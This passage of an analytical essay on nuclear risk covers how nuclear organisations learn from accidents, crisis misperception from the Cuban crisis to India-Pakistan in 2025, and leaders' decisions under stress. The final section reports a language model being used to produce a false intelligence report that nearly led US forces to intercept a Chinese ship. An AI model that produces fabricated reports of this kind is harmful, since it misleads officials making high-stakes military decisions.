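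Secrecy is part of the reason nuclear organisations have trouble learning from accidents. Podvig thinks that secrecy and the separation of nuclear organisations from one another limited what the Soviet military could learn from its own incidents, though he can't establish whether it learned anything internally. In the American case, Sagan had to get much of his material from classified files three decades after the crisis. The 1979 staff may well not have heard of the 1962 tape, in which case they couldn't have learned from it.

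Inquiries also tend to stop once they have found a person or a part to blame. Perrow observed that investigators usually blame the operators first, because then the organisation needs only better training and can leave the system as it is. He added that they treat whatever conditions they find after an accident as its cause, without checking how many other sites had the same conditions and no accident. Judging by its published result, the 2022 inquiry fits this pattern. Three officers were dismissed, but their replacements will work with the same equipment.

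Success is the hardest obstacle to overcome. Sagan argues that organisations have little incentive to review their operations while they believe they are doing well. Toton and Scouras report that after the Cuban crisis the Defense Department praised its own "exemplary" professional competence and the Air Force judged its performance outstanding. This praise was fair in that the crisis had ended without war, but an organisation that has just earned it will not look hard for faults such as a miswired klaxon.

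Outside regulators might help, but nuclear weapons programmes seldom have strong ones. Sagan wrote in 2001 that the chairman of India's nuclear power regulator lost his post after identifying safety problems in reactors. The director of the country's main weapons research centre appointed the board that was supposed to monitor him.

### Which remedies the record supports

Defenders of high-reliability theory can fairly reply that in every one of these cases something stopped the error before it became a catastrophe. Several cases also led to real safety improvements, which engineers in most industries would call a respectable record of learning. The Air Force ended its airborne alert with nuclear weapons after Thule. Soviet crews switched to fitting warheads only after a missile was in its silo and fuelled. NORAD redesigned its test messages, and Norway changed how it gives notice of its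 rocket launches.

A contained error can suggest either that the system catches errors or that it keeps producing them. The Hudson Institute calls attention to Sagan's phrase for this problem, "the catch 22 of close calls". One way to interpret such an error is to ask what contained it. At Thule the bombs' design worked as intended, which counts in favour of the engineers. At Volk Field an officer in a car stopped the interceptors, which counts in favour of allowing people on the spot to act. At Vandenberg, as far as anyone knows, nobody on the other side was looking, and in 2022 the outcome depended on Pakistan. Those two outcomes are almost no evidence about the organisations that made the mistakes.

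Perrow made a related point about the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in 1984. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly if the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses had been different. Those plants' safety records did not show that they had avoided a disaster by luck.

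The record supports some of the four remedies better than others. Leaders' attention clearly matters, since the Minot flight happened after nuclear work had lost much of its priority. But Dulac and colleagues point out that safety was the main purpose of most of the organisations the Berkeley group studied. A nuclear force exists to be ready to fight, and its leaders are most likely to put readiness first in a crisis.

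The evidence for redundancy is strongest when the checks work in different ways, as satellites and radars do. Adding another device of the same kind, or another tired inspector, helps much less. A check can also create danger, as the Thule bomber did when it could have destroyed what it was monitoring. Discipline alone did not produce a safety culture at Malmstrom. Trial and error has fixed particular faults, usually after a failure too public or too expensive to ignore, but it has been much worse at preventing similar errors elsewhere.

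Loosening the coupling has stronger support than any of the four measures. This means keeping warheads off aircraft, storing them apart from missiles or requiring more time before anyone can act. Dulac and colleagues recommend it in general, and both the Soviet accident record and the American decision after Thule support it for nuclear weapons. But governments abandon it when they feel threatened. India normally kept its warheads separate from its missiles when Sagan wrote, and Pakistan probably did too, but Indian officers believed that Pakistan had begun preparing its nuclear forces during the 1999 fighting at Kargil in Kashmir.

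Sagan even worried about giving Pakistan better safety technology. He wanted the United States to help it store and transport its weapons securely, but not to share devices or advice for handling them on alert. With those devices or that advice, Pakistan's officers might assemble their weapons and send them into the field because they believed it was now safe.

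## How states misread each other in a crisis

If Pakistan sent its nuclear weapons into the field, India would see the movement and have to guess the reason. From outside, a government that readies nuclear weapons because it fears an attack looks much like one that is planning to attack.

A misreading can grow in steps. One state takes a precaution or carries on with a routine exercise. Its opponent mistakes this for preparation for an attack and raises its own readiness. The first state knows it meant no harm, so it can't see why a peaceful opponent would react this way, and it takes the reaction as confirmation of hostile plans.

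### The spiral

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this process, which he called the spiral model, in a 1976 book on misperception. He contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which the main danger is looking weak to an aggressor. The two models imply opposite policies, because a show of strength may restrain an aggressor but frightens a state that only wants to be safe. Governments often don't know which kind of opponent they have. Jervis thought leaders made the problem worse by assuming that others could see their peaceful intentions.

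A government that assumes it frightens nobody can overestimate the threat when a rival goes on alert. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is planning an attack, and then sees the rival go on alert. A rival planning an attack would go on alert nine times in ten. If a rival that was merely frightened would do so six times in ten, the alert raises the chance of a planned attack only to about 7%. But a government convinced that it frightens nobody might put the second figure at one in ten, and the same alert would then raise its estimate to about 32%.

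Alerts are hard to interpret, even for a careful observer. Perkovich (2026) points out in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* that a state may change its nuclear posture to prepare a launch, to impress an opponent or to protect its weapons from a first strike. Attempts at reassurance can be ambiguous too. In September 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, the Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport to begin talks. Chinese leaders feared that the visit was a "smoke shell" to hide a coming invasion.

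### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

In work published in 1982 and 1991, the American political scientist Barry Posen described *inadvertent escalation*, in which conventional operations threaten an opponent's nuclear forces and so push it towards using them. In a conventional war with the Soviet Union, for example, NATO aircraft attacking air defences might have destroyed radars that also warned of nuclear attack, and NATO ships protecting Atlantic convoys might have sunk Soviet missile submarines while hunting for attack submarines.

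NATO commanders could have destroyed Soviet radars and submarines without any nuclear purpose, since such attacks are ordinary practice in war. Soviet leaders could have mistaken the attacks for the start of a first strike, and their second-strike force would have been shrinking while they decided what the attacks meant.

The pressure to launch quickly depends on how many weapons a state can lose and still retaliate. Soviet planners expected enough of their mobile missiles to survive, but a state with a small arsenal can lose fewer.

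### Two U-2 flights on 27 October 1962

On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft strayed over Siberia while collecting radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. According to Katzenstein's *The Missiles of 1962* (2025), Soviet fighters were about to intercept it but held their fire when it corrected its course. In other accounts, the fighters could not climb high enough to reach it. American interceptors carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to meet the U-2.

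The flight was routine and had nothing to do with Cuba. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber. The complaint was reasonable, because a government might expect a lone aircraft to probe its defences just before an attack.

The other U-2 was photographing Cuba. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces there, had decided to use his anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck his sites, and Moscow approved this. The U-2 was not attacking, but two of Pliyev's generals had watched it on their screens for over an hour and thought they should shoot it down. HistoryNet reports that when they telephoned his headquarters, an aide said he was unavailable, possibly because he was ill. They gave the order without him, and the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, was killed.

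The Soviet defence minister, Malinovsky (1962), reported to Khrushchev the next morning that the aircraft had been shot down with two missiles at 21,000 metres to keep its photographs from reaching the Americans. Russian sources who know of his later message to Pliyev describe it as only a mild reprimand.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers took the shooting down of an American U-2 over Cuba for a deliberate escalation by Moscow. They had agreed days earlier that if a U-2 was shot down, American aircraft would bomb the missile site responsible. Kennedy decided to wait. If he had followed the plan, American bombs would have killed Soviet troops in retaliation for an attack that Khrushchev had not ordered.

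During the Cuban missile crisis, neither government knew how much it had misjudged. Katzenstein describes how Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned at a 1992 conference in Havana that about 40,000 Soviet troops had been in Cuba. American planners had assumed 10,000 and had also missed the short-range nuclear weapons already there. McNamara was so shocked that he had to hold on to the table, and he put the chance of nuclear war after an American invasion at 99%.

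That figure is more a measure of his alarm than an estimate. Katzenstein writes that the local commander controlled those weapons for several days, but Soviet orders published since then show that Malinovsky told Pliyev not to use them without Moscow's permission. The two claims are compatible, since an order doesn't physically stop a commander whose troops are being overrun. But the order does make nuclear use less certain than McNamara thought.

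During the Cuban missile crisis, Schelling expected Khrushchev to suffer a humiliating defeat and could not understand why the people around Kennedy were so anxious. In his theory, leaders become more careful as they approach the brink, and wars start through decisions rather than accidents. Kennedy and Khrushchev did become more careful, and both came to fear an inadvertent war more than they feared each other. But the generals in Havana and the pilot over Siberia did not share that caution, and the two leaders learned of their actions only afterwards.

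### Submarine B-59

That evening, American ships and aircraft forced a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, dropping practice depth charges as a signal to come up. B-59 was one of four submarines that had left the Kola Bay at the start of October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. Washington had issued a notice explaining the procedure on 24 October, but the submarine crews appear never to have received it. The National Security Archive observes that the sailors below may have heard the charges as something very different from a signal.

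The evidence is more complicated than popular accounts suggest. They say that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo and that Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard, saved the world by refusing his consent.

Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit, first made the story public in 1995. In his account, reproduced in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky lost his temper and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then controlled himself, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

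Arkhipov's only known public account is a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. In his account, B-59 surfaced because its batteries were exhausted, and the danger came afterwards, when American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinded Savitsky with searchlights and fired more than 300 shells close to the submarine. Arkhipov said that a captain in that position could have dived at once, believing that he was under attack. He offered this as a hypothetical. He did not say that anyone had called for a nuclear torpedo, and he left out his own part.

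Arkhipov's silence is weak evidence against Orlov's account. According to the National Security Archive, Arkhipov resented the newspaper story as an attempt to defame the Soviet forces, and the commanders tried to suppress the incident for almost 40 years. The report they drafted in December 1962 does not mention it.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky, on the conning tower, thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov was not aboard Savitsky's submarine, however, and must have heard this from others.

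Two more officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, said that Savitsky had called for the torpedo. Peace News compared their accounts with Orlov's and notes that in all three he gave the order under water, before he decided to surface. Ketov gives a different time and place. Perhaps Savitsky panicked twice, or perhaps decades of retelling merged two moments. American deck logs confirm the tracking, the practice charges and the surfacing that evening, but they can't show what the crew said.

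Historians now generally accept that Savitsky briefly believed he was at war, that he called for the nuclear torpedo, and that Arkhipov helped to calm him. There is little support for the version in which three officers formally voted and only Arkhipov refused. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive says two other officers would also have had to confirm the order before anyone could fire.

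The B-59 incident is a nearly pure case of what Posen later described. The US Navy was carrying out a conventional operation that it considered restrained, against a submarine it did not know had a nuclear weapon.

### Able Archer 83

In 1983 a NATO exercise raised the alarm. Two years earlier, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, had told his officers that their main task was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting intelligence effort was called Operation RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

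A directive of February 1983 told KGB stations abroad which signs of a Western attack to look for. The National Security Archive (2018) describes seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, including checking the stocks in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. Some of the other tasks, such as watching missile depots, might have revealed a real attack. The directive warned that the West would probably disguise an attack as manoeuvres, so an officer who took that seriously could not be reassured by learning that NATO was holding an exercise.

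American policy gave Moscow further reasons to worry. The US Navy flew aircraft towards Soviet airspace and turned them back at the last minute. According to an official American history, these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". In spring 1983 naval aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, believed they could arrive in about six minutes.

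Able Archer 83 ran from 7 to 11 November, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. It rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear war and was the final stage of months of manoeuvres, during which the United States had flown 19,000 troops to Europe. Katzenstein lists features that resembled real preparations, including radio silences and a countdown to general alert.

The KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky reported that during NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise, Moscow wrongly told its stations that American forces in Europe were mobilising. Aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Western intelligence also reported that the Soviet Union moved nuclear weapons to their delivery units and stopped all flights except intelligence missions. A Soviet missile officer, Viktor Yesin, later recalled that his forces went on combat alert, though he never came close to launching.

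Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert but advised against an American alert in reply, which would have been the next step in the spiral. He acted on instinct and did not know how worried Moscow might be.

*The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) describes how American analysts then disagreed about what had happened. The first CIA analysis, written by Fritz Ermarth and issued in 1984, concluded that Soviet leaders did not really expect a war. Ermarth argued that the CIA knew Soviet military procedures well enough to tell real preparations from "rattling their pots and pans". That spring Reagan asked his ambassador to Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just making propaganda, and no record of the answer has turned up. Robert Gates, who ran CIA analysis at the time, later concluded that the fear was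 real, even if the Soviets may not have thought an attack was imminent.

In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, criticised the 1984 estimate for being too confident. It concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger without realising it. Its report remained secret until 2015.

Sceptical historians think the danger has been exaggerated over time. Some called the literature an "echo chamber" that relied on the same few sources, Gordievsky above all. Simon Miles, who worked in Warsaw Pact archives, argued in 2020 that RYaN was still being built in 1983 and that Soviet-bloc officers recognised Able Archer as an exercise. Senior Soviet figures said after the Cold War that they had never heard of Able Archer. But Jones points out that Soviet analysts knew the manoeuvres as Autumn Forge. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev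 didn't remember Able Archer, but he recalled Autumn Forge as among the most dangerous manoeuvres.

Documents released since then support both sides of the debate. Andropov's 1981 speeches confirm much of what Gordievsky said about RYaN. In November 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, complained in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were getting harder to tell from a real deployment, and a General Staff journal repeated the point the following February. But in 1981 Andropov also told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war, though not willing to start one, adding, "Maybe I am wrong." The National Security Archive, which takes the scare seriously, has found no evidence that a launch was imminent.

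I think the fear was genuine in parts of the Soviet leadership, though it was also useful as propaganda. The danger was mostly in what would have happened after another provocation or an American alert.

### Signals over Ukraine

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the problem has been too many signals. Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats by December 2024. Perkovich thinks only one of them was a real threat. He distinguishes *allusions*, which mention nuclear weapons without threatening imminent use, and *gestures*, which are visible movements of nuclear forces, from *preparations* to use the weapons. He considers a threat credible when a leader who can order a launch makes a specific demand, the situation is desperate and the weapons are being readied.

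The exception came in September and October 2022, when Russian forces were losing ground around Kharkiv and Kherson. Putin said on 21 September that Russia would use all its available weapons to defend its territory, and that he was not bluffing. American intelligence told President Biden that there was up to a 50% chance of nuclear use if the Russian lines collapsed and control of Crimea was in doubt. The evidence for this estimate is still secret. Perkovich has heard only vague hints that it included activity around shorter-range weapons.

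A government that treats every allusion as a threat may abandon an ally unnecessarily, and after 134 empty warnings it may ignore a serious one.

Western governments tried to keep their actions from looking like preparations for war. Biden said publicly that he would not send troops or seek to remove Putin, and officials regularly announced that they had seen no Russian preparations for nuclear use. France, by contrast, sent three of its four missile submarines to sea in March 2022 without announcing it, expecting Russia to notice. Perkovich reads this as a show of resolve, which it probably was, but a state expecting a nuclear war would also send its submarines to sea.

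### India and Pakistan, 2019 and 2025

India and Pakistan misread each other in February 2019, after Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp in Pakistan and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot. The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said Indian officials told him that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack and that India was considering its own escalation. Pakistan's army chief told US officials that India had moved first. Pompeo said it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

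The former Indian diplomat Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, suspects that Pompeo's account is somewhat exaggerated. He also notes that warning of nuclear danger was a reliable way to get Washington involved. So, as with the Soviet Union in 1983, it is hard to tell real fear from fear voiced for political advantage. Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister, tried to telephone Narendra Modi during the crisis, but the Indian side refused the call.

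The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 went much further. After gunmen killed 26 civilians in Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan on 7 May. Over the next three nights the two sides exchanged drones, missiles and artillery fire, and on 10 May India attacked nine military airfields before a ceasefire that afternoon. President Trump said his administration had "stopped a nuclear conflict".

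Two Carnegie studies, one from each side, contradict the simple version of that claim. Sood found that neither country made nuclear threats. Moeed Yusuf, a former Pakistani national security adviser, and Zeb likewise write in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (2026) that there was "no nuclear signalling of note". Both countries still keep their nuclear forces several steps away from readiness, and the Pakistani study found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun those steps in any crisis it examined. Perkovich, summarising both papers, adds that neither side perceived a threat from the other.

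The closest thing to a signal was a planned meeting of Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. Yusuf and Zeb say the prime minister called the meeting and then cancelled it, while Sood records only the defence minister's statement that it had not taken place. Vice President Vance had called the war none of America's business, but American policy changed within a day, partly because of reports of the planned meeting and intelligence that Washington has not described.

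Both studies were written by people who have served their governments and may want them to look responsible. But their agreement here is persuasive because they come from opposing sides and disagree about almost everything else. It shows that neither government was preparing a nuclear war for Trump to stop. The fighting was not necessarily safe, though, because the kind of escalation Posen describes can happen without either side making a threat. One of the airfields India hit, Chaklala, is near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officers could have taken that strike for the start of an attempt to disable the arsenal.

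They apparently did not, and the distance between warheads and launchers gave both sides time to find out what was happening. That distance may shrink. Sood writes that India is developing sealed canisters so that it can deploy its mobile missiles faster, and Modi has said that India will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war.

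## How people decide under time pressure and fear

Keeping warheads away from launchers gave Indian and Pakistani officials time to find out what was happening in 2025. An American president who hears that missiles are on the way would have only minutes, and would probably be frightened and short of sleep. Whether the threat of retaliation still restrains someone in that state depends on what has gone wrong with their judgement. "Irrational" is too loose a word to describe the problem, because people use it for at least four different things.

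### Four things called irrationality

The most ordinary kind of error is biased judgement. A leader who is sober, rested and wants to survive may still misjudge the facts or the odds in a predictable direction, for instance by overestimating the chance that an opponent will back down. Many such errors leave deterrence intact. As Waltz's point about losing two cities or ten suggests, a leader can be badly wrong about the scale of retaliation and still be deterred. The dangerous errors are believing that no retaliation will come and being too ready to believe a warning of attack.

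Stress, exhaustion, drink and illness can also impair judgement that is normally sound. Vadim Orlov said the temperature aboard the submarine B-59 had passed 45°C and men had begun to faint before Savitsky lost his temper. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir of the Cuban crisis that the strain was too much for some of his brother's advisers. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, describe people in a crisis falling back on mental shortcuts and gut feeling. Because impairment comes and goes, a threat that deters a leader almost all the time may fail when the leader is impaired, and the opponent usually can't tell when that is.

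Some people reason well but accept destruction in pursuit of their goals. In October 1962 Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded Cuba, the Soviet Union should strike them with nuclear weapons. McNamara recalled Castro telling him in 1992 that he had known Cuba would be destroyed. The threat of retaliation can't deter a leader who has already accepted it, and clearer thinking would not help. This is the only one of the four that defeats deterrence outright, but it seems to be rare among people who control nuclear weapons. Castro did not control any, and Khrushchev, who did, was appalled.

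A leader may also pretend to be reckless. Richard Nixon hoped that if Moscow thought he might do anything, it would press North Vietnam to settle. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to create that impression, and bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over the Arctic. Historians have found little sign that it changed Soviet policy. This kind of bluff relies on deterrence, since only an opponent who fears destruction will give way. But a convincing bluff also makes the opponent expect an attack. In the earlier calculation about alarms, this raises the opponent's prior probability of war, so the next false alarm looks more believable.

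### Leaders who talk themselves out of a threat

The best-known evidence on biased judgement is in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), by Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein. They argued that leaders who feel they have to act, often because of political trouble at home, tend to play down warnings that acting will end badly. Psychologists call this *motivated bias*. Better information does not correct it, because the leader has a reason to explain the information away.

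Lebow's case was Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, which Britain held and Argentina claimed. General Leopoldo Galtieri took over Argentina's military government in December 1981, when inflation was above 100% and the economy was shrinking. On 30 March 1982 police broke up one of the largest protests the regime had faced. Argentine troops landed on the islands on 2 April.

The government had drawn up the plan before the protest, believing that Britain would not fight for islands 8,000 miles away and that the United States, which Argentina was helping in Central America, would stay neutral. Neither belief was absurd. Britain had announced that it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship in the area, and it kept a few dozen marines on the islands. On the evening before the landing, President Reagan telephoned Galtieri and warned him that Britain would fight, but Galtieri went ahead.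 Cheering crowds then made it very hard for him to withdraw, and by mid-June he had lost the war and his office. Lebow saw the same habit in London, where ministers did not want to pay for a proper garrison or face Parliament with a compromise, and so had their own motives for thinking Argentina was bluffing.

Waltz could fairly answer that the Argentine junta was risking only a small war, and that it would have been more careful if it had faced losing Buenos Aires. Nobody expected Britain to use its nuclear weapons. Still, the junta's mistake was mostly about whether Britain would act, and much less about how much damage it could do. Nuclear weapons leave plenty of room for that kind of mistake, because people can doubt that anyone would use them even when there is little doubt about the damage they would do.

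The more serious objection is about how the cases were chosen. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal argued in 1989 that studies of this kind look mainly at failures of deterrence. If eight out of ten failures involved a leader in trouble at home, that trouble looks like a cause, unless it was just as common among the successes. Lebow and Stein replied that successes are hard to identify, because a state that does not attack may never have meant to. Both points seem largely right. The cases establish that motivated bias happens and show how it works, but they don't show how often leaders under the same pressure were deterred by a threat.

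### What people choose in experiments

An experimenter can avoid that problem by deciding who faces which situation. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent study, an online survey of 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. Participants read a mock news article in which Iran had attacked the United States and the two countries were fighting a ground war that America was expected to win. Participants could let the war continue or end it by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had developed the scenario in earlier work, modelling it on Truman's choice in 1945.

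The researchers randomly varied two numbers. The first was how many American troops would die if the ground war went on. This ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version gave no figure. The second was how many Iranian civilians the bomb would kill, either 100,000 or 2 million.

Expected American deaths had a large effect on whether participants chose the bomb. About one in seven chose it when the article gave no figure for these deaths, and more than one in five did when the figure was 100. When it was 40,000, half of those offered the smaller strike and 36% of those offered the larger one chose the bomb.

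The number of Iranian deaths mattered much less. Across all versions, 31.6% chose the strike that would kill 100,000 people and 27.6% chose the one that would kill 2 million. Slovic calls this *psychic numbing*: feelings stop growing as the number of victims grows. For example, a news story about one trapped child can move people more than a famine's death toll.

Numbing is probably only part of the explanation. About 70% of participants preferred the ground war, and many of them thought it wrong to use nuclear weapons or kill civilians, so twenty times as many deaths could hardly change their answer. Some of the others compared the two death tolls and wrote that killing 100,000 Iranians to save 40,000 Americans was acceptable but killing 2 million was not.

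Later in the survey everyone saw both strikes side by side, along with the ground war:

| Strike seen first | Chose it at first | Later chose the 100,000 strike | Later chose the 2 million strike | Later total for any strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | about 35% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Support for the larger strike collapsed. But in the group first offered that strike, support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose by about twelve points, because a strike killing 100,000 people now seemed the more humane option. One participant called it "kind of like a bargain". Support hardly changed in the group first offered the smaller strike. Both groups ended up with the same three choices, so the gap between 32% and 40% must come mostly from which strike they saw first.

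That finding matters for war planning, because officers give a president a menu of prepared options. Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* that governments already use research on decision-making when designing personal finance and public health policy. Slovic and colleagues want every nuclear menu to include a real non-nuclear option.

Personality had a strong effect too. The survey asked about eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Respondents who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Republicans chose the strike about twice as often as Democrats, but most of that difference disappeared among people who were equally punitive.

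These findings do not test deterrence directly. In the scenario, Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so participants were weighing other people's lives without fearing for their own cities. Numbness to enemy deaths weakens the moral barrier to using nuclear weapons, but it does not obviously weaken the fear of retaliation.

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality experiment in which the participant plays the president, hears that Russian missiles are on the way and has about fifteen minutes to choose from a short list of strikes or hold back. Most participants in early trials reportedly ordered a strike. The time pressure brings the experiment closer to a real alarm than a questionnaire, although participants know that nobody will die. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* also lists a manuscript by Weiner, Slovic, Kütt and others on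 how the set of choices affects decisions in a nuclear crisis.

It is unclear how far these results apply to leaders, who have briefings, advisers and perhaps a sense that the decision is real. The few studies of people closer to power have had mixed results. In research described in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 89% of military respondents expected to feel strong anger after a major escalation against their side, while 29% expected strong fear. That is a little worrying, since deterrence works through fear and angry people tend to take more risks. But people are poor at predicting their own emotions, so these answers may not show how the respondents would feel in a real crisis.

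Harrington and Downer doubt that cognitive psychology has nearly as much to offer nuclear strategy as its advocates believe. One good reason is that economists can check a laboratory result against millions of real purchases, while nobody has a record of real nuclear decisions under attack. The direction of the laboratory effects probably carries over to nuclear decisions, because leaders have the same kind of brain as everyone else, but the percentages almost certainly do not.

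### One person's decision

In the United States all these weaknesses can matter at once, because the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. This *sole authority* covers a first strike as well as retaliation. The president would normally consult advisers if there was time, but does not need their agreement or that of the defence secretary or Congress. The president chooses an option and reads out a code to prove who is speaking. Officers then check that the order is genuine, but it is not their job to judge whether it is wise.

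The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a safeguard. Truman wanted to keep the decision away from generals who might treat the bomb as one more weapon, and the arrangement still protects against a reckless commander. But it concentrates the whole risk in one person. Satellites, radars, conferences and four command posts all help stop a false report from reaching the president, but none of them guards against a bad decision if one gets through.

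In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. In the summer of 1974, Nixon faced removal from office and was drinking heavily. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, by his own later account, was so worried that he told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. No written order has turned up, and he had no clear legal power to give one. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the command that runs American nuclear forces, told senators in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order but, when asked what would happen next, said he did not know exactly.

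Requiring a second signature for a nuclear strike might add some protection. About a third of the participants in Slovic's survey fell into the most punitive group, so by a rough calculation, two people picked independently would both come from that group about one time in nine. But a president chooses the defence secretary, so they would be more alike than two people picked independently, much as both members of a crew at Malmstrom could share the same bad habits.

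Slovic and colleagues conclude that no one person should hold the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and that procedures should guarantee time for reflection and dissent. This is easy to arrange for a first strike, since nothing forces the timing, but much harder when a submarine missile leaves three minutes to decide. If Podvig is right that the Soviet general secretary could not order a launch alone, shared control is at least possible.

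### Doubt as a safeguard

So far, people who had to judge a nuclear alarm have generally doubted it. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, listed thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that individuals had several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. The false-alarm record supports this conclusion well. Petrov reported his alarm as false, the Pentagon duty officer in October 1979 held back a call that he should technically have made, and nearly all the Soviet missile command centres ignored a mistaken order to go on combat alert.

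Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had agreed with his handlers on a telephone signal that would mean a Soviet attack was imminent. The signal came in November 1962, after the KGB had arrested him. The British officer who received it guessed that Penkovsky had been caught, and did not raise the alarm.

He was right, but he had decided on a hunch. If the signal had been genuine, he would have suppressed a warning that Penkovsky had risked his life to be able to send. Someone who is free to ignore a false alarm is also free to ignore a real one, or to act on their own when they should wait, as two Soviet generals in Cuba did in October 1962 when they had Major Anderson's U-2 shot down.

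The Chatham House list also has a selection problem, the opposite of the one in *Psychology and Deterrence*, where Lebow and his colleagues mostly studied failures. Every event on the list ended without nuclear use, so whoever made the last decision in each is bound to look prudent. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an officer facing a serious alarm has a 95% chance of making the cautious choice. The chance of thirteen cautious choices in a row is then about 51%. A clean run of thirteen is therefore compatible with people making the wrong choice one time in twenty, although later checks would probably catch many of those errors.

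Lewis and colleagues asked how sustainable prudence was and whether it held in every nuclear state. Unal and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in 2022, were more guarded about intuition. They examined Petrov's alarm, Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket, and argued that decision-makers need to balance intuition with reasoning. That is reasonable, but it gives little guidance to an officer with four minutes to decide. The 2014 recommendations by Lewis and colleagues are more practical. They include buying time for decisions, involving more people in a crisis and avoiding large exercises when tension is high.

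The people who doubted these alarms mostly had other evidence to check them against, and their job was to judge whether a report was true. Their caution is therefore weak evidence of how a president would respond when asked to order a launch.

### Would automated advice be steadier?

Computers do not get tired, drunk or frightened of losing office, but a person still has to judge their advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as an incoming missile. The Patriot operators had very little time and trusted the classification. Petrov, by contrast, had doubted his system's warning.

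Language models have brought the problem into intelligence work. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces made plans to intercept the ship. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model.

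Slovic and Lin (October 2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argued that even an accurate AI system may make things worse by giving a numbed and hurried leader more true information, faster. Participants in the Iran survey had correct casualty figures and still responded weakly to them. In one of Slovic and Lin's examples, the system correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official reads too much into the movement. The argument is plausible, but the survey did not involve AI, so nobody has yet measured the effect.

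The quality of advice also depends on the experience behind it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a main obstacle. There are thousands of calm days to learn from, but very few crisis days like 27 October 1962.

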